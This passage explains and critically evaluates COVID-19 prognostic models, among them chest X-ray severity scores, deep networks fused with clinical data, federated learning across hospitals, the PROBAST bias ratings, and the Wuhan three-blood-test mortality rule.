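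Shamout and colleagues suggest that one reason was that few large datasets held images, clinical measurements and outcomes for the same patients. Public image collections mostly recorded the diagnosis and little about what happened next. Teams with access to a hospital's own records could do more. In March 2020, researchers working with the Spedali Civili in Brescia, one of the Italian hospitals with the most COVID-19 patients, began developing models to predict the risk of death at several points during a patient's stay. *Prognosis Prediction in Covid-19 Patients from Lab Tests and X-ray Data* (2020) describes these models, which used data from more than 2,000 patients.

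### Scoring the damage first

The simpler way to use a chest X-ray is to turn it into a severity score and use the score like any other predictor. Inflamed or fluid-filled lung tissue blocks more X-rays than healthy lung, so it shows up as a white patch, or opacity. A radiologist can grade how much of the lung is affected and how white it looks.

The RALE score (Radiographic Assessment of Lung Edema), which doctors devised before the pandemic to measure fluid in the lungs, does this on a scale from 0 to 48. The radiologist divides the lungs into four quarters and gives each one 0 to 4 points for the area covered: none, under 25%, 25 to 50%, 50 to 75%, or more. Each area score is then multiplied by 1 if the opacity is hazy, 2 if it is moderate and 3 if it is dense. The four products add up to the total. For an invented patient:

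| Quarter | Area covered | Area points | Density | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | 10% | 1 | hazy: 1 | 1 |
| Upper left | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| Lower right | 60% | 3 | moderate: 2 | 6 |
| Lower left | 30% | 2 | hazy: 1 | 2 |

The total is 9. A logistic regression can then include the score, as in this example with invented weights:

log-odds of death = −6.5 + 0.06 × age + 1 if oxygen saturation is below 92% + 0.08 × RALE

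For a 70-year-old with low saturation, the risk is 21% if the X-ray is clear, 36% with a RALE score of 9 and 57% with a score of 20. Fitting the model takes no more patients than fitting any other small regression, and a doctor can check the score against the image. But a radiologist has to score every X-ray, which is hard to arrange in a crowded hospital. Researchers included RALE-type scores in several points systems, some of which a London team later tested.

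A neural network can do the scoring instead. In *Predicting COVID-19 Pneumonia Severity on Chest X-ray with Deep Learning* (2020), three experts graded X-rays from a public collection for the extent of the damage (0 to 8) and the opacity (0 to 6). The researchers took a network that others had trained on large sets of X-rays from before COVID-19 and fitted a regression from its outputs to the experts' grades. On average, its predictions were off by 1.14 points for extent and 0.78 for opacity. These errors measure agreement with the experts, not how well the score predicts what will happen to the patient.

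*Initial chest radiographs and artificial intelligence (AI) predict clinical outcomes* (Mushtaq, Pennella and colleagues, 2021) reports on 697 patients who came to the emergency department of one Italian hospital. Software estimated the percentage of the lungs that was opaque, and radiologists gave each X-ray a RALE score. A software score of 30 or more predicted death or intensive care admission about as well as a RALE score of 12 or more, and both links remained after adjustment for other factors. The team argues that such software could matter most where staff are scarce.

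According to Laino, Ammirabile and colleagues (2021), in *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, Mushtaq and colleagues adjusted for demographics and chronic illnesses. Doctors also know a patient's oxygen saturation, and the software's score was linked to blood oxygen levels, so the X-ray score may have repeated much of what a pulse oximeter already showed. Laino and colleagues also describe a neural network score by Li and colleagues that was associated with intubation or death within three days of admission. That association does not show how much the score would improve the predictions of a model that already has the vital signs.

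### Training a network on the outcome

A severity score reduces the image to one number that doctors already considered important. Other teams trained a network to predict outcomes directly from the image, hoping it would find signs of coming deterioration that radiologists did not know to look for. Shamout and colleagues did this at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York.

Their convolutional network treats an image as a grid of brightness values and slides small grids of weights, called filters, across it. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the brightness values underneath and adds up the results. One filter might give high values at edges. The next layer applies its own filters to those results, so later layers can respond to larger patterns, such as a hazy area at the base of a lung. A network like this has more than ten million weights, and the team had 2,943 patients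 to train it on, so it would probably have overfitted badly if it had started from random weights.

**Pretraining** reduces this problem by first training the network on a different task for which data are plentiful. The NYU team used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of more than 100,000 X-rays from before the pandemic, labelled with 14 findings such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. A network that has learned to recognise these findings already has filters suited to chest X-rays.

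**Fine-tuning** continues the network's training on X-rays from COVID-19 patients. The researchers replace the last layer, which named findings, with one that estimates the risk of deterioration. For each X-ray, the software calculates a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. If the network predicts a 20% risk, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, if the patient deteriorates and −ln 0.8, or 0.22, if the patient stays stable. The software then adjusts all the weights to lower the penalty, and repeats this many times. Each adjustment is small, so the network keeps most of what it learned in pretraining. The team also flipped, rotated and shifted the images at random to make them harder for the network to memorise.

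The network estimated the risk of deterioration within 24, 48, 72 and 96 hours, where deterioration meant death, intubation or admission to intensive care. It scanned the whole image and made a rough map of the areas that most affected the risk. It then cut out six small squares from those areas, examined them in more detail and combined the results of both steps.

**Fusion** brings in the clinical data. The NYU team trained a separate boosted-tree model on vital signs, blood tests, age, weight and body mass index, and took a weighted average of the two risks:

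combined risk = λ × image risk + (1 − λ) × clinical risk

They chose λ using patients kept back from training. For the 96-hour prediction it was 0.64, so an image risk of 30% and a clinical risk of 50% would give a combined risk of 37%. This is called late fusion because it combines the predictions of separate models. In joint fusion, a single network receives the image features and the clinical measurements together, so it can learn, for example, that a certain opacity is more worrying in an older patient. *Multi-objective optimization determines when, which and how to fuse deep networks* (2022) criticises the COVID-19 literature for using only simple fusion methods.

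### What the images added in New York and Italy

The NYU team tested the system on 718 patients whom they had not used for training, and used only X-rays from the emergency department. All had tested positive, and the X-rays dated from 3 March to 13 May 2020. The team left out any image taken after the patient had already deteriorated. In 20% of the test examinations, the patient deteriorated within 96 hours. These are the C indexes:

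| Time after the X-ray | Images alone | Clinical data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.695 | 0.747 | 0.765 |
| 48 hours | 0.716 | 0.739 | 0.749 |
| 72 hours | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.769 |
| 96 hours | 0.738 | 0.770 | 0.786 |

Images alone always did worse than clinical data alone, and adding them to the clinical data raised the C index by only 0.010 to 0.019. At 96 hours the 95% confidence interval was 0.727 to 0.813 for clinical data alone and 0.745 to 0.830 for both together, so the difference could be due to chance. The gain appeared at all four time horizons, but these were not independent tests because they used the same patients. On another reported measure, which depends more on how many of the flagged patients really deteriorate, adding the images made the 96-hour score slightly worse, from 0.523 to 0.517.

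Examining image regions in detail helped very little. The NYU design, which used X-rays at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, had a C index of 0.738 at 96 hours, compared with 0.736 for a standard network given X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224.

The gain was probably small because damaged lungs also lower a patient's oxygen saturation and speed up their breathing, and the clinical model already included both measurements. An X-ray can also understate a patient's risk. Shamout and colleagues show an X-ray of a 74-year-old man who had less visible damage than two other patients but deteriorated sooner and needed intubation after 24 hours. They add that COVID-19 can cause blood clots and strokes, which would explain some of the cases the system missed.

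The network predicted deterioration better than two radiologists who had only the X-rays. The radiologists, with 3 and 17 years' experience, judged the risk from 200 of the test X-rays, half of them from patients who deteriorated within 96 hours. Their C indexes for 96 hours were 0.740 and 0.713, compared with 0.808 for the network. Shamout and colleagues suspect the radiologists did worse because doctors did not yet know which patterns predict deterioration. But radiologists don't normally forecast a patient's course from the image alone, and the clinical model, which used no X-rays, scored 0.787 on the same patients.

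An earlier version of the image network also ran silently at the hospital, with no effect on care, from 22 May to 24 June 2020. It had a C index of 0.717 on 375 new examinations, compared with 0.748 in the test before it was installed. Only 38 of the 375 examinations were followed by deterioration, so the 0.717 estimate is imprecise.

In Italy, *AIforCOVID* (Soda, D'Amico and colleagues, 2021) addressed the same question using X-rays, clinical data and outcomes for 820 patients admitted to six hospitals in spring 2020. The team made the data available to other researchers. They compared three approaches, each of which combined clinical data with features from the X-rays. Some of these features were handcrafted, meaning that researchers defined them in advance, for example as measures of texture or of variation in brightness. Convolutional networks learned the others from the images.

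Soda and colleagues used both ordinary tenfold cross-validation and leave-one-centre-out validation. For the latter, they trained the model on five hospitals and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each hospital had served as the test. Testing on an unseen hospital is harder than testing on a random split. In the abstract, they call performance promising in both tests and conclude that images and clinical data could both provide useful information, which is a weaker claim than that the images improve on the clinical data.

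*Predicting Clinical Outcomes in COVID-19 using Radiomics and Deep Learning* (2020) also used both handcrafted and learned features. The study analysed 530 X-rays from 515 patients with COVID-19 at a hospital in New York State and had 174 more X-rays from a hospital in New Jersey. Even teams that combined data from several hospitals usually had hundreds of patients, while the collections used for pretraining had tens of thousands.

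### Training across hospitals without pooling data

Hospitals could have solved the data shortage by pooling their records, but privacy law, ethics approval and questions of ownership make pooling slow. Federated learning avoids this by sending the model from hospital to hospital without moving patient data.

The best known example for COVID-19 extends a model called CO-RISK. Buch, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Prediction*, built the new model from the records of 11,060 patients with suspected or confirmed infection at five emergency departments around Boston. For the 7,056 who had an X-ray, a neural network combined the image with the clinical data, and for the rest a random forest used the clinical data alone. The team trained the model at two hospitals and tested it at the other three, where its C index was 0.95 for predicting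 mechanical ventilation or death within 24 hours.

That figure needs a caveat, because the patient's oxygen device at the time of the visit was one of the inputs. At the three test hospitals, 62 patients were already on a ventilator at first presentation, and 144 were on one at some point in the next 24 hours. If most of the 62 stayed on one, the model could identify about two-fifths of the ventilated patients from the treatment they were already receiving. In the team's analysis, the oxygen device was among the four most important items in the clinical record, along with oxygen saturation, breathing rate and age.

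The comparison by Buch and colleagues does not support their further claim that CO-RISK outperformed doctors at deciding who should go to intensive care. They judged each decision by whether the patient needed a ventilator within 72 hours. When the threshold was set so that CO-RISK identified 67% of the patients who did, the same share as the doctors, it wrongly selected 4.7% of the other patients, compared with 3.4% for the doctors.

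In *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, Dayan, Roth, Zhong and colleagues (2021) retrained this model under the name EXAM with data from 20 institutions on four continents. A central server sent the same starting model to every hospital. Each hospital trained it for one pass through its own patients' data and sent back the changed weights, but no patient data. The server averaged the weights, counting hospitals with more data more heavily, and sent the average out for the next round, for 200 rounds in total.

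If hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 cases return values of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.55 for one weight, the new shared value is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.55. The same calculation happens for every weight being trained.

Someone who intercepted the updates might be able to reconstruct parts of the training images. To reduce this risk, the team tried sending only the largest 25% of the changes in each round, and the model performed about as well.

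EXAM used joint fusion. A network pretrained on CheXpert, another large public X-ray collection, turned each image into 512 numbers, and a second network combined these with about 20 items from the patient's record, including age, vital signs, blood tests and the oxygen device. The team trained the second network but kept the image network fixed, because some of its layers adjust to the average values in the local data and became unstable when data differed between hospitals. The image features therefore came from pretraining on other diseases and were not fine-tuned on COVID-19 outcomes.

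The model was trained to predict a patient's oxygen support within 24 or 72 hours, scored as 0 for none, 0.25 for low-flow oxygen, 0.5 for high-flow oxygen or a mask ventilator, 0.75 for mechanical ventilation and 1 for death. Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the support patients received did not always match what they needed, since many hospitals gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution early in the pandemic.

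The researchers compared EXAM with models that each hospital trained on its own data. For the 24-hour prediction, EXAM's C index averaged 0.920 across the hospitals, while the local models averaged 0.795 on their own hospital's patients and 0.667 on other hospitals' patients. The gain is large partly because some of the local models were bound to be poor. According to the study's supplement, the 20 sites contributed between 24 and 2,994 cases, and 24 is too few to train a good neural network. The supplement also reports that only 5,172 of the 16,148 cases (32%) had a positive PCR test. Because the hospitals had not pooled their data, the team could not check whether ordinary training on all the cases would have done better.

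*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025), a later study of 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals, supports this reading of the gain. Federated training raised the C index by an average of 0.060 for a neural network and 0.053 for a random forest, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression. The substantial gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. Federated learning apparently helps most when a small hospital uses a method that needs a lot of data, and a simple regression may need it much less.

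Dayan and colleagues then tested EXAM, unchanged, at three more hospitals in Massachusetts. All three belonged to the same health system as five of the training hospitals, so the test was not fully independent. At the largest, with 840 patients, the average C index was 0.944 at 24 hours and 0.924 at 72 hours. At the chosen threshold, EXAM identified 95% of the patients who died or needed a ventilator within 24 hours and correctly cleared 88% of the others. Only 22 patients had that outcome, so EXAM would have raised about 21 correct alarms and 97 false ones.

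These results don't show what the X-rays contributed, because Dayan and colleagues did not report EXAM's performance with images alone or clinical data alone. The oxygen device at arrival may explain much of its accuracy, as it may for CO-RISK. A patient already on high-flow oxygen will often still need it the next day. At the largest test hospital, 608 of the 840 patients were breathing ordinary air 24 hours after they arrived.

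### A later test in intensive care

*Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction* (Lu and Nemati, May 2026) found a much larger benefit from X-rays, though in intensive care patients in general and not in people arriving at hospital with COVID-19. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Lu and Nemati predicted which patients in two San Diego intensive care units would need mechanical ventilation within 24 hours. They started with Vent.io, an existing model that uses only the electronic record, and added chest X-ray features from networks pretrained on large collections of medical images.

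The NYU average gave the image the same weight for every patient. Lu and Nemati's model instead calculates a separate weight for each patient from the record and the image, so it can rely more on the X-ray in some cases than in others.

With X-rays the AUROC was 0.860, compared with 0.752 for Vent.io. But at the thresholds the researchers had set in advance, the model with X-rays identified 39% of the patients who went on to need a ventilator, while Vent.io identified 74%. The model with X-rays correctly ruled out 83% of the other patients, compared with 37% for Vent.io. Its higher AUROC suggests that a lower threshold would have identified more of the patients who needed ventilation with a reasonable number of false alarms, but a hospital that used the model as tested would have missed most of them. The doctors in the study did worse, identifying 3 of the 14 patients who needed ventilation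 among the 247 they assessed. Their median confidence in their predictions was 8 out of 10.

All the estimates are uncertain because the numbers are so small. The models' sensitivities fit 17 and 9 out of 23, and no whole number of patients out of 14 would produce them, so the models and the doctors were apparently not judged on exactly the same set of predictions.

Some of the 0.108 gain may come from retraining rather than from the X-rays. Lu and Nemati retrained the Vent.io part of their model together with the image part, on 17,167 intensive care stays, and compared the result with the established Vent.io model. A comparison with a version retrained on the same stays without images would show how much of the gain came from retraining.

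## Why were most of the models judged unreliable?

Most of the models described so far had reported C indexes between 0.75 and 0.95, but Wynants and colleagues doubted most figures of this kind. In the final version of their living review, they rated 545 of the 606 prognostic entries at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. A high risk of bias means that the way researchers chose their patients or analysed their data has probably distorted the accuracy they report, usually upwards. Such a model may still be good, but its published C index is weak evidence of that.

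### The PROBAST checklist

The reviewers rated the models with PROBAST, a checklist published in 2019. Forty experts agreed on its content over seven rounds of questionnaires (Wolff, Moons and colleagues, *PROBAST*). It has 20 questions in four domains, and a "yes" always points to a low risk of bias. Reviewers can still rate a domain as low risk after a "no" if they judge that the flaw did little harm, but one domain at high risk puts the whole study at high risk.

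The table gives the number of entries that Wynants and colleagues rated at high risk in each domain.

| Domain | What reviewers check | Entries at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Did the researchers study the kind of patients the model is meant for, and were their exclusions reasonable? | 107 (18%) |
| Predictors | Did they measure the predictors in the same way for everyone, and would a doctor have the values when making the prediction? | 27 (4%) |
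| Outcome | Did they define the outcome in advance, record it in the same way for everyone and keep the predictors out of its definition? | 106 (17%) |
| Analysis | Did enough patients have the outcome, and did the researchers deal properly with missing data, overfitting and the measurement of accuracy? | 530 (87%) |

For 151 models, a quarter of the total, the analysis was the only weak domain. Their developers had collected suitable data on suitable patients, so better statistics could have avoided the problem.

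PROBAST is strict, and its users often disagree. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023) covers 139 reviews that used it. The kappa for agreement between raters ranged from 0.04 to 0.26, depending on the domain (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly every study gets the same rating, so these figures may exaggerate the disagreement. In the living review, two people assessed each study and settled their differences by discussion.

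Evidence also suggests that models rated at high risk of bias perform worse on new patients. Researchers applied a short version of PROBAST to a registry of 556 older clinical prediction models and rated 95% of them at high risk, so the COVID-19 figure is not unusual. When tested on new patients, the high-risk models lost a median of about 12% of their ability to rank patients by risk, compared with about 1% for the low-risk models. The low-risk group had only 20 models, but the difference is large.

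### What the errors do to the numbers

Wynants and colleagues found that 408 entries (67%) had too few patients or outcomes, 338 (56%) had an incomplete or unsuitable evaluation of accuracy, 290 (48%) handled missing data poorly and 250 (41%) did not properly account for overfitting. Many entries had several of these faults.

Small samples make overfitting more likely and tests less precise. Among models for patients with a diagnosis, the median external validation had 299 patients, of whom 42 had the outcome being predicted. By a standard formula, a model with a true C index of 0.80 would score between about 0.72 and 0.88 in 95% of tests of that size. Good results attract more attention, so the results people notice tend to be too high. If five teams each built a model with a true C index of 0.80 and tested it on a different group of this size, the best of their five results would be about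 0.85 on average.

*Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID-19-associated mortality* describes a model built from age, sex and three blood tests. Its AUROC was 0.91 in the patients used to build it, 0.80 to 0.88 in a second group and only 0.60 in a third. Differences between the groups of patients may explain some of the fall. The first figure was also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.00.

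Overfitting does the least damage when researchers measure it and correct for it, but the developers of 96 models (16%) did no validation. Others validated their models internally without repeating every modelling step. Many researchers also split one dataset at random and call the second part an external test. Wolff and colleagues classify this as internal validation, because the two parts differ only by chance, and consider it wasteful, because it leaves fewer patients for building the model.

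Missing data distort a model when the gaps are related to how ill the patients are. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 200 of them die. Doctors order a certain blood test mainly for patients who worry them, so 160 of those who die and 240 of those who survive have it. A team that drops everyone without the test is left with 400 patients and a death rate of 40%, twice the real one. Its model will then predict risks that are much too high for the next 1,000 patients. For 127 entries (21%), the developers dropped incomplete records, and for another 205 (34%) they did not report how they handled missing data.

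The C index could not reveal that error, because it depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Calibration is the measure most likely to reveal a team's other mistakes, so an evaluation that reports the C index but omits calibration counts as a source of bias.

### Patients without an outcome, and outcomes that depend on beds

Studies in early 2020 usually ended while many patients were still in hospital, and some teams left those patients out of their analysis. In the British data of Docherty and colleagues, a third of patients were still in hospital, and leaving them out would have raised the death rate from 26% to 39%. Knight and colleagues later recorded a death rate of 32% in the same national study.

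Leaving these patients out can also raise the C index, because the people with the longest stays are often the hardest to predict. In the earlier example of ten invented patients, the C index was 0.81. Patient B had a predicted risk of 50% and survived, while patient F had a predicted risk of 25% and died. Suppose the study ended early, while B was still recovering and F had not yet got worse, and the team excluded both. Two deaths and six survivors remain, which makes 12 pairs. The model ranks all 12 correctly, so its C index rises to 1.

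Wynants and colleagues recommend a time-to-event analysis instead, which uses each patient's data for as long as researchers observed that patient. But the usual methods assume that patients who are no longer observed have the same future risk as those who remain. That is reasonable for someone still on the ward when the study ends, but not for someone who was well enough to go home after four days. Treating discharge and death as competing outcomes avoids this assumption.

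Another difficulty with using intensive care admission as an outcome is that it depends on how many beds are free. Suppose that 100 patients arrive in a quiet week and the hospital moves 20 of them to intensive care. A month later, another 100 arrive who are just as ill, but the unit is nearly full and takes only eight. A model built on the first week's data would predict 20 admissions in the later week. Testing it on a random half of the first week's patients would not reveal the error, because both halves had the same supply of beds.

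A model's accuracy can also be inflated when the outcome it predicts is nearly the same as one of its predictors. Doctors decide on intensive care partly from a patient's oxygen saturation and breathing rate, so a model that uses the same measurements can score well by reproducing their decisions. Sometimes the outcome is itself defined using one of the predictors. One of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested in London, developed in China by Huang and colleagues, predicted "severe" COVID-19. Patients could count as severe if they breathed at least 30 times a minute, and one of the model's four predictors was a rate above 24 on admission. A patient who arrived breathing 28 times a minute therefore had the predictor and was close to meeting the definition of severe.

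### Three blood tests from Wuhan

One of the best known models of 2020 shows how several of these problems can combine. Yan and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, used the records of 485 patients at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan. Using data from 375 of these patients, they applied XGBoost to pick the three most useful of 74 blood tests: lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), C-reactive protein (CRP) and lymphocytes as a percentage of white blood cells. They then trained a single small decision tree on the three, and reported that it could predict about ten days ahead, with more than 90% accuracy, which patients would die.

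The tree is short enough to memorise. Trisotech's *COVID19 Model of Yan for Mortality*, a software company's version of the rule from the team's preprint, gives these cut-offs and death rates:

| LDH (U/L) | CRP (mg/L) | Lymphocytes | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 or more | any | any | 98% |
| under 365 | under 41.2 | any | 0% |
| under 365 | 41.2 or more | over 14.7% | 25% |
| under 365 | 41.2 or more | 14.7% or less | 85% |

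Under the model, a patient with an LDH of 360, a CRP of 120 and 16% lymphocytes has a 25% risk of death, but the risk would be 98% if the LDH were 365. Age makes no difference to the result, although Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, reanalysed the same 375 records and found that 82% of patients above the age threshold of 62 died, compared with 15% of those below it. Among patients of 62 and over, 60% of those with an LDH below 470 still died.

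The more serious problem is that Yan and colleagues trained the tree on each patient's last blood sample, which could be from the final day or two of life for those who died and was from shortly before discharge for survivors. Ferreira showed how much the timing matters by dividing patients at the median value of each test. With the first sample after admission, 9% of patients with a low LDH died, as did 7% of those with a low CRP. With the last sample, nobody with a low value on either test died. The median LDH also fell from 328 to 261 between the two samples, presumably because the survivors had recovered. A tree trained on last samples therefore learns mainly to separate dying patients from those well enough to leave, which a doctor can usually do without it.

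Yan and colleagues tested the tree on the other 110 patients, of whom 13 died. With so few deaths, 90% accuracy is not impressive, because predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 97 of the 110, or 88%. The tree's recall, the share of deaths it identifies, is also very uncertain. A rule that identifies 11 of 13 deaths could plausibly have a long-run recall anywhere from about 58% to 96%.

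Another research group downloaded the team's data and code and repeated the training 1,000 times. Each time, they trained a tree on a random 70% of the 351 patients who had all three tests, and then tested it on the same 110 patients. The results for survivors hardly varied, but the results for deaths did:

| Measure for deaths | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of deaths that the tree predicted | 0.86 | 0.62 | 1 |
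| Precision: share of predicted deaths that happened | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The best trees found all 13 deaths and the worst missed five, though they differed only in which patients happened to be in the training set. The group used the same three blood tests for every tree. Choosing the tests again each time would probably have made the results vary more.

### The same rule at different death rates

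Of the 351 patients, 159 (45%) died, compared with 12% in the test group. Precision depends heavily on the death rate, even if the rule works equally well on each kind of patient.

The average results above imply that the rule correctly clears about 95% of survivors, a specificity of about 0.95. A recall of 0.86 means that it finds about 11.2 of the 13 deaths. If those make up 70% of its alarms, there are also about 4.8 false alarms among the 97 survivors, or 5%. The table applies the same recall and specificity to 1,000 patients at three death rates.

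| Death rate | Deaths the rule finds | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, as in training | 387 of 450 | 28 of 550 | 0.93 |
| 12%, as in the test | 103 of 120 | 44 of 880 | 0.70 |
| 4% | 34 of 40 | 48 of 960 | 0.42 |

At a fatality rate of 4%, most of the patients who the rule predicts will die would survive. That is close to the highest rate then reported for all confirmed cases, 4.3%, so a doctor who used the rule on everyone who tested positive would face roughly this rate. At 30%, the rate in British hospitals in spring 2020, precision would be 0.88. The calculation also favors the rule by assuming that recall and specificity stay the same among milder cases, whose blood tests are probably harder to tell apart.

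The death rate at Tongji was well below the one in the training data. Members of the same team later reported that 17.4% of 1,479 patients admitted there up to 8 March 2020 had died.

### How far ahead blood tests can predict death

Yan and colleagues based their claim of ten days' warning on all 251 complete blood samples from the test patients. They applied the tree to each sample and checked how often it was right one day before death or discharge, two days before, and so on. The results were unstable even one day before the outcome, when recall ranged from 0.67 to 1 across the 1,000 repetitions, depending on the split.

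Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Time-to-Death Longitudinal Characterization of Clinical Variables and Longitudinal Prediction of Mortality*, examined the timing directly. They studied 1,252 patients admitted to Stony Brook University Hospital in New York State, of whom 14.5% died, and built a separate model for each day before death or discharge. The models used six blood tests and the breathing rate. The team also trained models on four blood tests in New York and tried them on the 375 patients from Tongji, whose records Yan and colleagues had used to build their rule. These are the AUROCs:

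| Days before death or discharge | Stony Brook | Tongji |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Prediction was excellent on the last day, good for the three or four days before it and much weaker earlier. At Tongji, predictions made a week ahead were close to guessing. At Stony Brook, the AUROC was 0.59 with measurements from admission, and recall fell even faster, from 0.80 on the last day to 0.34 four days before.

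This study has some of the faults covered by PROBAST. Chen and colleagues left out patients who were still in hospital, chose their predictors by testing them one at a time and did not measure calibration. Their admission figure understates what doctors can predict on arrival, because the seven measurements did not include age or oxygen saturation. The 4C Mortality Score, which includes both, reached 0.77. But these faults apply to every row of the table, so they are unlikely to explain why accuracy falls steeply with time.

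A doctor also cannot use the results for "one day before" or "nine days before", because nobody knows how many days a patient has left. It is more useful to know how well a test taken on a given day after admission predicts the outcome. *Serum Lactate Dehydrogenase Level One Week after Admission Is the Strongest Predictor*, a study from the Japanese COVID-19 registry, found that LDH on day 8 predicted death better than any other laboratory value, followed by the lymphocyte percentage on the same day. Both are among the three Wuhan tests, so Yan and colleagues had probably found real signs of severe disease. A result from day 8 comes too late to help decide whom to admit, though it may help with patients already on the ward.

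In *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*, however, researchers concluded that patients' first samples after admission were already enough to guide treatment. They fitted a decision tree with five features to these samples, and LDH alone sorted 87% of them with more than 96% accuracy. The samples came from the same Wuhan cohort, so this accuracy may not hold for new patients. Still, Ferreira also found a strong signal in the first samples, as 73% of patients with a high LDH died.

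These results may fit together if many patients in Wuhan were already very ill when they arrived. If a patient died three days after admission, their admission sample was also taken three days before death. In the Tongji data, Chen and colleagues found that LDH, CRP and lymphocytes differed from the start between patients who survived and those who died, and they suggest that these patients were more severely ill. Admission tests would then work well at a hospital that took late, severe cases and much less well where people arrived earlier in their illness.

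### The Wuhan team's side

In passages quoted in Asian Scientist's *These Three Biomarkers May Predict COVID-19 Death Risk*, Yan and colleagues argue that any hospital can do the three tests and that a short rule can help crowded hospitals prioritise patients. They also expected to repeat the procedure as more data arrived. Unlike most teams, they published their data and code, so other researchers could find the problems quickly. But doctors could use the rule very early. The University of Luxembourg, where one of the researchers worked, announced that a website in China already let doctors enter the three values and see the predicted outcome.

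The team's follow-up model addressed some of the criticism. It used the same three tests in a logistic regression, so it gave a probability of death instead of a yes or no, with no sudden jumps at a cut-off. The researchers trained it on the 1,479 Tongji patients, about 257 of whom died, which is plenty for three predictors. They tested it on 141 patients at another Wuhan hospital, 58% of whom died, and on 432 in Shenzhen.

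The model was also tested on samples taken at admission. It put 66% of the Tongji patients in a low-risk group, 6% in an intermediate group and 28.5% in a high-risk group. The 30-day death rates in these groups were 1.8%, 12.5% and 53.7%, respectively. Among 829 Tongji patients with the necessary measurements, the model's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.81 for CURB-65.

This is better evidence than the original paper offered, but it has weaknesses. The researchers trained the model on samples taken within ten days of death or discharge. The 829 patients were part of the group used to build it, and the other 650 lacked at least one measurement that the comparison needed. Follow-up ended on 8 March, the last day of admissions, so patients who arrived in late February could not be followed for 30 days. Only four of the Shenzhen patients died, so that test is weak evidence of how well the model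 recognises people who will die. The team acknowledged that most of its Tongji patients were severe or critical cases, and that other hospitals might have different laboratory, treatment and discharge practices.

When Gupta and colleagues tried the original three-test rule on London patients, using measurements from admission, its AUROC was 0.58.

### The models at low risk of bias

Of the 29 entries that Wynants and colleagues rated at low risk of bias, 22 are external validations, all from that London study of 411 patients. A low rating for a validation means that the test was sound, whether or not the model predicted well. The models' C indexes in the study ranged from 0.56 to 0.78.

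The other seven are new models, and researchers built all of them with British data.

| Model | For whom | Outcome | Predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCovid (four models) | The general population, with separate models for men and women | Hospital admission or death with COVID-19 | Age, ethnic group, deprivation, body mass index and chronic illnesses |
| PRIEST | People with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 in emergency departments | Death or organ support within 30 days | The NEWS2 measurements, age, sex and how active the person normally is |
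| Carr | Hospital inpatients | Death or intensive care within 14 days | NEWS2, oxygen flow, age and blood tests, among others |
| 4C Deterioration | Hospital inpatients | Death, ventilatory support or critical care | 11 measurements, including age, oxygen saturation, blood tests and whether the chest X-ray shows shadowing |

None of the seven models stands out for its algorithm or its C index. The two models for inpatients are logistic regressions, and Carr's model and PRIEST both start from a score that nurses already used. The C indexes ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. The highest probably belong to QCovid, because it is easier to rank a whole population by risk, with its many healthy young adults, than a ward full of sick people.

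The exceptions had enough patients with the outcome for their number of predictors, and they were carefully tested. This did not require a national study. Carr and colleagues built their model with data from two London hospitals, then tested it in three countries.

Gupta, Harrison and colleagues (2021) used far more data in *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model* and avoided most of the errors described above. They studied 74,944 adults in 260 hospitals, and 43% of those with a known outcome deteriorated. They chose the candidate predictors in advance from earlier scores and published research, so chance patterns in the data could not influence the choice. They took every predictor from the day of admission or, for patients who caught the virus in hospital, from the day staff first suspected it. They estimated missing values several times instead of dropping incomplete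 records.

They also kept patients who were still in hospital when the study closed. Everyone had at least four weeks of follow-up, and the team counted patients who were still in hospital without an event as not having deteriorated, because the risk falls with time since admission. This will have been wrong for a few patients, but it is much safer than excluding them. The outcome combined critical care with death and ventilatory support, so it depended less on whether a critical care bed was free.

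To test the model, the team divided Britain into nine regions and set London aside. They built the model on seven of the other eight regions and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each of the eight had served as the test region. A random split would have put patients from the same hospitals in both the development and test data. Accuracy was consistent across the regions. The team then built the final model on all eight regions and tested it on 8,239 patients in London. The C index was 0.77 and the calibration slope was 0.96. Calibration-in-the-large was 0.00, meaning that the predicted number of deteriorations was almost exactly right.

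A large dataset was not enough to earn a low rating. The 4C Mortality Score came from the same national study and was based on data that included more than 11,000 deaths, but it is not among the seven. Wynants and colleagues describe its calibration plot as hard to interpret. Models with a low rating could also predict risk inaccurately in some settings. The QCovid models underestimated risk for high-risk people in an external validation until researchers recalibrated them, and the calibration of the Carr and 4C Deterioration models varied from place to place.

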